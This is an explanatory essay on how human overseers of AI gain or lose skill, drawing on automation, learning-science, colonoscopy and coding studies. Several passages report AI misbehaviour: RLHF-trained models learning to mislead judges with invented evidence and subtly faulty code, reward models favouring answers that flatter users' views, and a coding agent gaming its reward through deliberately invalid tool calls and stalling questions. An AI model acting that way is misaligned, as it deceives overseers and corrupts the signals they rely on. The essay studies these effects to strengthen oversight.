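# Designing AI oversight work so that human overseers grow more competent

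## What AI overseers do and why their skill matters

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces or does and stepping in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and they measure its success by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. AI developers also depend on it because they train their models partly on people's judgments of model outputs. An overseer is anyone who rates, checks, approves or corrects an AI system's work. The oversight pipeline includes how outputs reach the overseer, how the overseer judges them, and what happens to those judgments.

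All of this assumes that overseers are competent and stay competent. But checking, like any work, can build people's skills or let them decline. A doctor who corrects machine-written reports for five years may become more or less skilled, and much may depend on how the hospital organizes the checking.

### Five kinds of oversight work

Rating answers feeds most directly into training. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and mark the better one. Developers can train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the main model to earn high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used Chatbot Arena votes this way in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Models now do some of the rating. *I would rather quit NLP than read another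 paper like this* (2026) lists open preference datasets, some of which rely on human raters and others on models of the GPT-4 class.

Other overseers check critiques, which are statements of what is wrong with an output and why. For example, one model might write a program to sort customer records, and a second model might report that the program crashes when two customers share a surname. The overseer has to decide whether the fault is real and whether the second model has overlooked a worse one.

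In a debate, the overseer is the judge. Two models might argue for opposite answers to a question about a long story that the judge has not read, each quoting passages in its favour. The judge then picks the answer that held up better. Debate and model-written critiques are methods of scalable oversight, which is meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives a wider definition, in which any weaker system reliably supervises a stronger one. In some of this research, a small model takes the person's place.

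Approving actions is the newest of these jobs. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a computer's command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they scrutinise some kinds of request far more than others.

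Finally, professionals sign off AI drafts. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a specific patient. The radiologist can look at the scan and form an independent view. A lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted contract has a harder task, since the worst fault may be a missing clause.

### What an overseer has to know

Knowledge of the field can help a person catch errors in AI work they could not have done themselves. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes an accountant at a restaurant chain, called Maya in the paper, whose employer gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote the code, which she could not have written herself. She still caught its mistakes, such as totals for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days,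 because she could check the results against her Excel reports and the company's accounts. These checks would not reveal a fault in the code that left today's totals correct.

People who can do a task do not automatically have the separate ability to find errors in it. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues looked at how students with Python experience judged programs that a model had written. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs, such as very large numbers, where bugs were likely to be. They might have done better with more time.

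An overseer also needs to know how AI systems fail, because they fail differently from human colleagues. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who treat fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan describes. These shortcuts would often be sensible with a human colleague. General knowledge about AI is only a start. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes it from critical appraisal, the ability to test a particular output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and one's own reasoning, and treats appraisal as the better protection.

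Overseers also need to judge their own reliability accurately. Too little trust in their own judgment leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, while too much leads them to introduce errors by overruling correct outputs. Confidence is a poor guide where experts disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had experts rate AI answers about mental health. Their agreement on one factor, boundaries, was 0.087, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In such a field it is hard to say what a more skilled overseer would do differently, and a reward model trained on the ratings would pick up individual raters' habits along with real differences in quality.

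### Deskilling, never-skilling and upskilling

Unaided skill is how well a person does a task, or finds errors in the work, without AI help. Assisted performance is how well they do when that help is available. Assisted performance can rise while unaided skill falls, and an employer who looks only at finished work will notice only the rise.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. The physicians Berzin and Topol discussed both in a *Lancet* essay that Pakenham-Walsh (2025) excerpts, prompted partly by signs that experienced colonoscopists had lost some proficiency after working with AI. They also described mis-skilling, in which people adopt the AI's errors or biases. Never-skilling can affect experienced people as well as students. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that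 a clinician with long general experience may still know little about a particular presentation, and is closer to a beginner in that area.

Upskilling, the improvement of skills a person already has, gets less attention than deskilling. In the interviews for *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, all the people working to deliver AI tools raised the risk of deskilling, and no stakeholder mentioned upskilling. The same tool might cause either. A researcher quoted by JMIR reports deskilling where AI replaces mental effort, and early signs of upskilling where the tool requires it.

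### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The worry that supervising a machine erodes the skill needed to supervise it predates modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) raised it in *Ironies of Automation* about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. In Bainbridge's account, the designer regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

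Taking over requires skills that the operators no longer use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Operators' knowledge also suffers, because people recall best what they use often, and a working understanding of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching does not replace this. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

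The loss of skill can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge observed that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills they had built before automation. Their successors would not have those skills. This failure to acquire skills is now called never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the loss of existing skills that the former operators face.

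Monitoring is hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The problem is deeper when designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough. The operator then has no adequate standard for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Scalable oversight is an attempt to make that task possible. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on human training.

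Bainbridge's argument may apply only partly to AI oversight. It has some supporting studies, but it comes from work where seconds can matter, while a lawyer reading a draft contract can take an afternoon. Bainbridge also acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. An overseer who sees many flawed outputs might stay in practice the same way, provided they notice the flaws.

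Approving agents' actions fits the argument most closely. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests. This looks like the vigilance problem, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach fifty requests. Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces the human check, and the testers were not working on their own projects.

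That product is an automated classifier, which caught 89% of the same commands. Since August 2026 it has been the default approver in Claude Code on most individual and team plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier therefore handles the routine decisions and leaves the difficult ones to the user, much as automation did in Bainbridge's plants. Judging by the test results, the change makes users safer. They probably lose little practice, given how little attention the testers seem to have paid to the requests.

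*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that in many cases reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human annotations can improve them further. In the professions, Rousse and Scapini cite research that finds fewer entry-level jobs in work exposed to AI, although economists still debate the cause. If this pattern holds, future professionals who oversee AI drafts will have less experience writing their own.

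### How weak approvals can feed back into training

When an AI overseer misses a fault, the fault gets through, just as it would if a plant operator missed one, but the overseer's approval may also become training data. The overseer's skill therefore matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people actually want.

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities. *R\** is 1 if an output is correct and 0 if not. *R*(human) is 1 if a person working under a time limit calls it correct. *R*(train) is the score from a reward model or some other stand-in for that person. Measuring *R\** takes experts with unlimited time, which costs too much at scale, so training pushes up *R*(train) instead. If people judge confident prose too leniently, the reward model learns to score it too highly. The model in training can then gain reward for answers that are wrong but convincing,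 where *R*(human) is 1 and *R\** is 0. In the next round, overseers see more of these answers, which are harder to judge.

There is good evidence for the early part of this loop. Overseers approve bad outputs, as Anthropic's testers did. User reactions also become training signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Training then amplifies what raters like. Studies summarised in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found that preference training makes answers longer and that length accounts for much of its measured gain. Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text and answers that match the user's views.

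Models exploit gaps in a scoring rule even when no person has judged badly. Cursor's training process at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Staff noticed and changed the reward in both cases.

Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and had 45 people judge outputs from before and after the training. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The judges' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. After training, the models more often invented supporting evidence or wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests a judge would run.

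These results are disputed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, reviews the code and concludes that much of the effect may be explained by major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. It reports no evidence for the original claim after correcting the bugs in one of the experiments. The post does not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how this incentive affects the accuracy of human judges under ordinary training remains unsettled.

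Mitchell and colleagues extend the loop by suggesting that the overseers themselves get worse. In their account, tired or disengaged people approve outputs quickly, and training on those approvals favours confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which then receive even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and argue for it without measuring it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues could not have confirmed it, even with flawless code. Each judge saw a question only once and did not know which version of the model had answered it, so a rise in errors would mean that the outputs had become harder to judge, but would not show whether the judges had lost skill. The difference matters because better tools might be enough to deal with harder outputs, while a loss of skill would call for changes in how the judges practise.

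## How skill grows with practice and fades with disuse

People can do well during practice and retain little of it, so watching overseers at work does not reveal whether they are gaining or losing skill. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) distinguish performance, which can be measured during practice or just after it, from learning, a lasting change that shows up later or on new problems. They review decades of experiments in which performance during practice did not match learning. In some, the conditions that produced the most errors during practice also produced the most learning.

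### Why good practice can look bad

In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Rohrer and Taylor taught people to find the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group practised one shape at a time, and the other practised the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second did better a week later. This is probably because someone who has just solved three problems of one kind can reuse the method without asking whether it applies. In mixed practice, as in real work, people have to decide which method to use. A lawyer who spends a morning looking only for missing termination clauses will get quick at it, but may still overlook one in an ordinary contract.

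Guidance can also make training look more effective than it is. In a 1968 study by Baker, people learned to follow a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided learners did better in training and on tests soon afterwards, so an employer comparing the two groups on the last day of training would have chosen guidance. Six weeks later, however, the unguided learners did better, and the guided ones had retained no more than people who had only watched.

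In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to generative AI. They recommend assessing how well people perform without AI, retain what they have learned, apply it to new tasks and detect errors, separately from what people and AI achieve together. By this standard, a study of AI help reveals little about learning unless it tests people without the AI, and it reveals more if the researchers wait before testing.

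Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve what people retain, such as mixing problem types or spreading practice over several days. Varying the problems can also help people cope with new ones. In a study of troubleshooting in a simulated chemical plant, trainees who practised on highly varied faults made more errors in training but later solved more new problems. This matters for overseers because a damaging fault may be one they have never seen.

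Recalling something also strengthens the memory of it. Roediger and Karpicke had people read a passage and then either reread it or try to recall it, without feedback. After five minutes, those who had reread it remembered more. After two days and after a week, those who had tried to recall it remembered more, even though they had recalled only about 70% of the passage and never saw the rest again. Even a wrong guess can help. People asked to guess which word goes with "whale" almost never say "mammal", yet once shown the answer, they remember the pair better than people who simply read it. Word pairs are very different from contracts, but these results give some reason to expect that overseers will learn more if they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict.

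Learners are poor judges of what builds lasting skill. In one survey, 93% of undergraduates rated cramming as more effective than spaced study. Overseers may likewise prefer the arrangement that teaches them least, so their satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence that it keeps them skilled.

These experiments support only limited conclusions. Many used word lists or simple arm movements, and some of the benefits were small. In one comparison, people who had practised recall remembered 25% of the words after two days, while those who had restudied them remembered 23%. Some difficulties also don't help people learn. Bad lighting, for example, would slow a reviewer down without improving their skill.

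### When help becomes a hindrance

Difficulty helps only people who know enough to overcome it. A trainee who has never seen a sound indemnity clause will not work out what one contains from a faulty one, and would probably learn more from a worked example. The same example may do nothing for a senior colleague, or may even hinder their learning. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains this through working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Strong guidance keeps beginners from being overloaded. People who already have the knowledge must still read the guidance and reconcile it with what they know, which leaves less attention for the problem.

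Tetzlaff and colleagues tested the idea in a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's summary, *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge did learn more when they had more support.

So one setting for AI help probably won't suit every overseer. An explanation beside each flagged error might teach a new overseer what to look for but hinder an experienced one. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, suggest that people between these two stages have the most to gain or lose. They can sense that an output is wrong but struggle to say why, so active checking could speed up their learning, while deferring to the AI could stop it. The idea is plausible but untested. The paper is conceptual, and its only new data are preliminary findings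 from 16 interviews about AI-assisted programming.

### When experience produces good judgment

People can practice hard, with the right amount of help, and still learn the wrong lessons. Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuitions serve them well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed. The paper treats skilled intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. People develop it only if their environment offers valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with an outcome, and they have an adequate opportunity to learn them.

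Researchers have largely agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified, according to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Fire commanders see many fires, and a burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but they have little to learn from, because if there were a public sign that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

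Expertise is also uneven. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such unevenness is the rule among professionals. An overseer who reliably catches coding errors may therefore have no particular skill at spotting security holes. Overseers can't detect this gap from how confident they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

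*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which a person learns with the one in which the person later applies the lesson. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, but differ systematically in a wicked one, where more experience may not help. For example, a personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the low scorers would have performed. If the strongest candidates later stop applying, the manager's past experience is no longer a good guide to the remaining applicants. And if new hires get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is.

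Even plentiful feedback can mislead. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was known for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The diagnoses always proved correct because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

Rating model answers, as users do on Chatbot Arena, gives people little chance to learn. Voting does not tell the user which answer was correct. Someone who asked for a program can run it and find out, but someone who asked about medieval trade probably never will. Some topics also lack valid cues. If experts barely agree on what makes a good answer about mental health, feedback from one of them mostly teaches the rater that expert's preferences. An employer could instead give raters plenty of feedback by scoring them on how often they agree with the majority, but if most raters overrate confident prose,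 this would teach the others to overrate it too.

Raters can also be inconsistent. In a study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein cite, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used no extra information, but they weighed the test scores the same way every time. A reward model trained on one person's ratings could be more accurate than that person for the same reason.

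People can probably learn to judge debates more easily in the laboratory than in real use. Researchers can choose questions with known answers and tell the judge after each debate which side was right. In real use, judges would face questions that people cannot settle for themselves, so their practice would not include the cases that matter most. A judge might learn, for instance, that a debater who avoids an awkward quotation is usually wrong. That cue could fail on harder questions, or disappear once debaters learn through further training to stop avoiding such quotations.

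People who approve or refuse an agent's actions get incomplete feedback on their decisions. A user who approves a bad command can easily notice a deleted folder, but not a leaked password. If the user refuses a command, it never runs, so the user doesn't find out whether it was harmless. Someone who had one bad experience early on may therefore keep refusing a whole class of safe commands. The larger problem is that most commands are probably harmless, so careless approval nearly always turns out fine, which could teach people to approve without reading. One way to supply the missing feedback is to place known faults, called seeded errors, among the real commands.

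None of the three jobs, as people usually do them, is a kind learning environment, but they have different faults and need different remedies. Raters mostly need someone to tell them the right answer, which is expensive but possible where one exists. That feedback is unavailable to people who judge debates on questions that nobody can answer.

### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the standard reference on skill decay, is a meta-analysis of 178 results from 8,719 people who learned a skill and then did not use it for a while. On average, their scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations. After more than a year the loss was 1.27 (the paper's abstract gives 1.4), though this figure is based on only three results. A loss of 1.27 would put the average person at about the tenth percentile of the group's scores just after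 training.

Some kinds of task faded faster than others. The table shows average losses in standard deviations, as Arthur and colleagues report them.

| Faded less | Loss | Faded more | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 0.75 | Cognitive tasks | 1.15 |
| Tasks scored on speed | 0.32 | Tasks scored on accuracy | 1.00 |
| Tasks with a fixed sequence, such as preflight checks | 0.71 | Open-ended tasks, such as problem solving | 1.04 |
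| Natural tasks, such as flying on instruments | 0.93 | Artificial tasks, such as mazes | 0.98 |

Finding faults in an AI system's work is cognitive and open-ended, and accuracy usually matters more than speed, so on these figures it is among the skills that fade fastest. But the comparisons combine gaps of a few hours with gaps of more than a year, and 88% of the results come from laboratory studies. The losses also do not grow steadily with time. They average 1.01 after one to seven days and 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because the studies at each interval used different tasks.

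Later work finds that skills fade more slowly and more regularly. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week and by 2.51 after more than a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimates that people who do not use a skill lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. Skills learned in workplace training may last longer still. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* finds an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of disuse.

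Tatel also found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the skill. The second result is encouraging for overseers, who rarely stop using a skill altogether. It also suggests that a few unaided cases a month could help maintain skill more than one would expect from so few. Tatel's results were inconsistent on whether skill fades faster for open-ended tasks than for fixed sequences, so that row of the table deserves less weight than the others.

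These studies mostly follow people who had recently learned something, while many overseers have years of experience. Experiments with word lists and machine-gun assembly have shown that continuing to practice a task after mastering it slows forgetting. A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years has had a lot of this practice and should lose skill more slowly than a new colleague. The veterans' skill can hide the risk to newcomers, as with Bainbridge's former manual operators.

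### A simple model of skill

A short equation can show how practice, feedback and disuse might combine. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

S(t+1) = S + a·p·f·(1 − S) − d·(1 − p)·S

Here S is the overseer's unaided skill at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for complete mastery. The overseer does a share p of the work with real effort and gets feedback on a share f of that work. The learning rate is a and the decay rate is d. The middle term adds skill, and it shrinks as S approaches 1 because less remains to learn. The last term removes skill in proportion to how much the overseer has and how much of the work they do without real effort.

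Skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

a·p·f·(1 − S) = d·(1 − p)·S

Solving for S gives the resting level, S\*:

S\* = a·p·f / (a·p·f + d·(1 − p))

Suppose a = 0.10, d = 0.02, and an overseer thinks hard about 30% of items and approves the rest with little thought, so p = 0.3. If feedback follows a fifth of the effortful work (f = 0.2), the gain coefficient a·p·f is 0.006 and the loss coefficient d·(1 − p) is 0.014. The resting level of skill is then 0.006/0.020, or 0.30. Raising f to 0.8 while the overseer's effort stays the same lifts the gain coefficient to 0.024 and more than doubles the resting level, to 0.024/0.038, or about 0.63.

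Increasing effort has an even larger effect, because it adds to the gain and also reduces the loss. Doubling p to 0.6 with f still at 0.2 gives a resting level of 0.60, almost as high as quadrupling the feedback. Which is easier to increase depends on the job. A manager can usually pay for more feedback, but an overseer with a queue of 400 items may have no time for more effort.

Change is also slow. In the low-feedback case, the gap between current skill and the resting level shrinks by 2% at each step. An overseer who starts at 0.9 would need about 34 steps to fall to 0.6, halfway to the resting level. If a step is a week, that takes about eight months, long enough for a pipeline to look healthy at its first few reviews. With weekly steps, a skill that the overseer never used would also halve in about eight months. That half-life is within the 2025 meta-analysis's range for movement skills,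 which makes d = 0.02 a reasonable value to try but does not validate it.

In the equation, skill without feedback always falls to zero unless every item gets real effort, yet the people who practised recalling a passage retained more of it without any feedback. The equation also treats a lost skill the same as one the person never had. Bjork (2009) distinguishes storage strength, which is how well established a skill is in memory, from retrieval strength, which is how easily the person can use it now. An overseer back from a long absence may have lost mainly retrieval strength and could recover quickly, while a colleague with the same test score who never had the skill would have to start from the beginning.

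A single learning rate cannot capture expertise reversal either, because help that raises a for a beginner may lower it for an expert. A single S also cannot describe an overseer who is good with code but bad with security. A more serious problem is that f measures how often feedback comes but not whether it is right, so the typhoid doctor's f would be close to 1. Finally, S measures skill against a fixed task. If AI outputs become harder to check, an overseer's S could stay the same while they catch fewer of the faults.

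## What happens to skill when AI does the work first

Studies of people's unaided skill after working with AI have had mixed results. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths on their own after their clinics introduced AI, while doctors in Norway did about as well as before. Programmers learned less about a new software library when an AI helped them use it, but customer-support staff kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant went down.

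### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so researchers usually judge endoscopists by how often they find at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the video during the procedure and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one.

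The Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025, covered 19 endoscopists who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and who had the software on some days but not on others. In the three months before the software arrived, according to Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Riva and colleagues report 795 procedures before and 648 after. A rough calculation that treats every procedure as independent puts the true fall between 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points.

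The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received the software, so other changes over those months, such as in the mix of patients, could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning and treats the Polish result as a signal from one before-and-after study, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

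The endoscopists may have searched less carefully rather than lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant exposure to such tools leaves clinicians less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. In a separate eye-tracking study, the eyes of people using the software travelled a shorter distance. Someone used to waiting for the software to mark a spot may keep searching that way when it is off. The speed of the decline also suggests reduced effort. The endoscopists were experienced and still averaged two or three unaided procedures a week, and research on skill decay gives little reason to expect them to forget much in three months. The difference matters to a clinic because lost ability would call for practice, while a lapse in attention might need only a reminder or a slower schedule.

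The Norwegian study is Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Yuichi Mori, of the University of Oslo, worked on both studies. Thirteen endoscopists at three outpatient clinics each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed.

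| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, each with at least 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Procedures | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third of them with AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | While AI was in use on other days | After AI had gone |
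| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% (experienced), 31.9% (less experienced) |
| Unaided rate later | 22.4% | 27.2% (experienced), 36.3% (less experienced) |

The software raised the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists' rate to 39.5% while they used it, but made no significant difference to the experienced group. After they stopped using it, neither group's rate differed significantly from where it had started, although individual rates moved in both directions. One experienced endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though with only 47 procedures in the last phase.

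Pedersen and colleagues think that timing explains the difference between the countries. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other patients in the months when they did their unaided procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of skill that lasts only while people are working with AI would show up in Poland but not in Norway. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues counts against this explanation. After the software was introduced, the researchers followed colonoscopies done without it for three years, and the detection rate did not fall. Endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster. But over three years, ordinary experience could have improved detection enough to hide a loss.

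The two teams also counted different things. The Norwegian registry records polyps that the endoscopist estimates to be at least 5 mm, and it doesn't require laboratory confirmation. Critics of detection software say that the extra growths it finds are mostly very small. If the Polish endoscopists had stopped noticing those, their adenoma detection rate would have fallen, but a count of larger polyps would have barely changed.

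Another problem is that the Norwegian phases ran in a fixed order and no endoscopist worked without the software throughout. For the less experienced endoscopists, about 17 months passed on average between the first phase and the last. Trainees would normally improve in that time, so an unchanged result could hide a loss of skill offset by growing experience. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time itself, which makes this less likely but does not exclude it.

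The less experienced group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% isn't good evidence of learning either. The three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did only 56 procedures between them in the last phase. If all seven had kept their starting rates, the group's figure would still have risen to about 35.8%, because the others did a larger share of the procedures. After adjusting for differences between endoscopists, there was almost no change (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). But this figure doesn't adjust for differences between patients. Those in the last phase were older, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences are associated with finding more polyps, so they could mask a small loss.

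A finding of "no significant loss" is compatible with a wide range of results. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, that implies a later rate between about 23% and 31%. The Polish figure of 22.4% is just below that range. A fall of two to five points would be consistent with both studies, as far as their different outcomes can be compared.

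Together, the studies suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to suffer a large and permanent loss of skill, but may suffer a modest one while the AI is in use. The Polish setup is more relevant to people who oversee AI, since they rarely stop using the tool. The software may still be worth having, because in a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, far more than the Polish endoscopists' rate fell. Neither colonoscopy study reports how often the endoscopists caught a growth that the software had missed, though catching what the AI misses is the skill an overseer needs most.

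### Learning a new library with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new skill, unlike the endoscopists, who already had the skill that AI might erode. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' programming experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. All could search the web and read the instructions. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request.

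Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the unassisted group 67%. The assisted group did not finish the two tasks significantly faster, but all of them completed both, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Anyone who checks AI-written programs needs to be able to debug them. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned debugging by making mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI, and far more of the unassisted group's errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. The researchers had not planned this breakdown of the quiz in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the overall gap.

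Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed the coding over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
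| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people in the first and last rows both began by having the AI write the code. Those in the last row then asked questions until they understood it, and their average score was more than twice that of the first row. Effort alone didn't help, as the people who had the AI repeatedly fix their code sent up to 15 requests, took the longest and learned the least. It also made no difference whether people pasted the AI's code or typed it by hand.

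This comparison cannot show on its own that asking questions protects learning, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious. The comparison is still a reason to run a trial that assigns people to a method.

The main result is sounder because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, but it comes from a single session. The programmers earned a flat $150, were told to work as fast as possible and had no need to know Trio afterwards. An engineer who has to maintain the code next month has more reason to read it. In the first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. They did the work at Anthropic and in its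 fellowship programme. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the finding does not serve its commercial interest.

### Giving up sooner

Using AI briefly can also change how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, 1,058 of whom remained in the main analyses. In the first experiment, participants solved fraction problems, and one group had a chat assistant, based on GPT-5, that already had each answer. After 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

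The people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an AI could meet that threshold by asking for answers. The groups therefore ended up different, as the analysis kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without.

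Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The AI group answered 71% of questions correctly and the others 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

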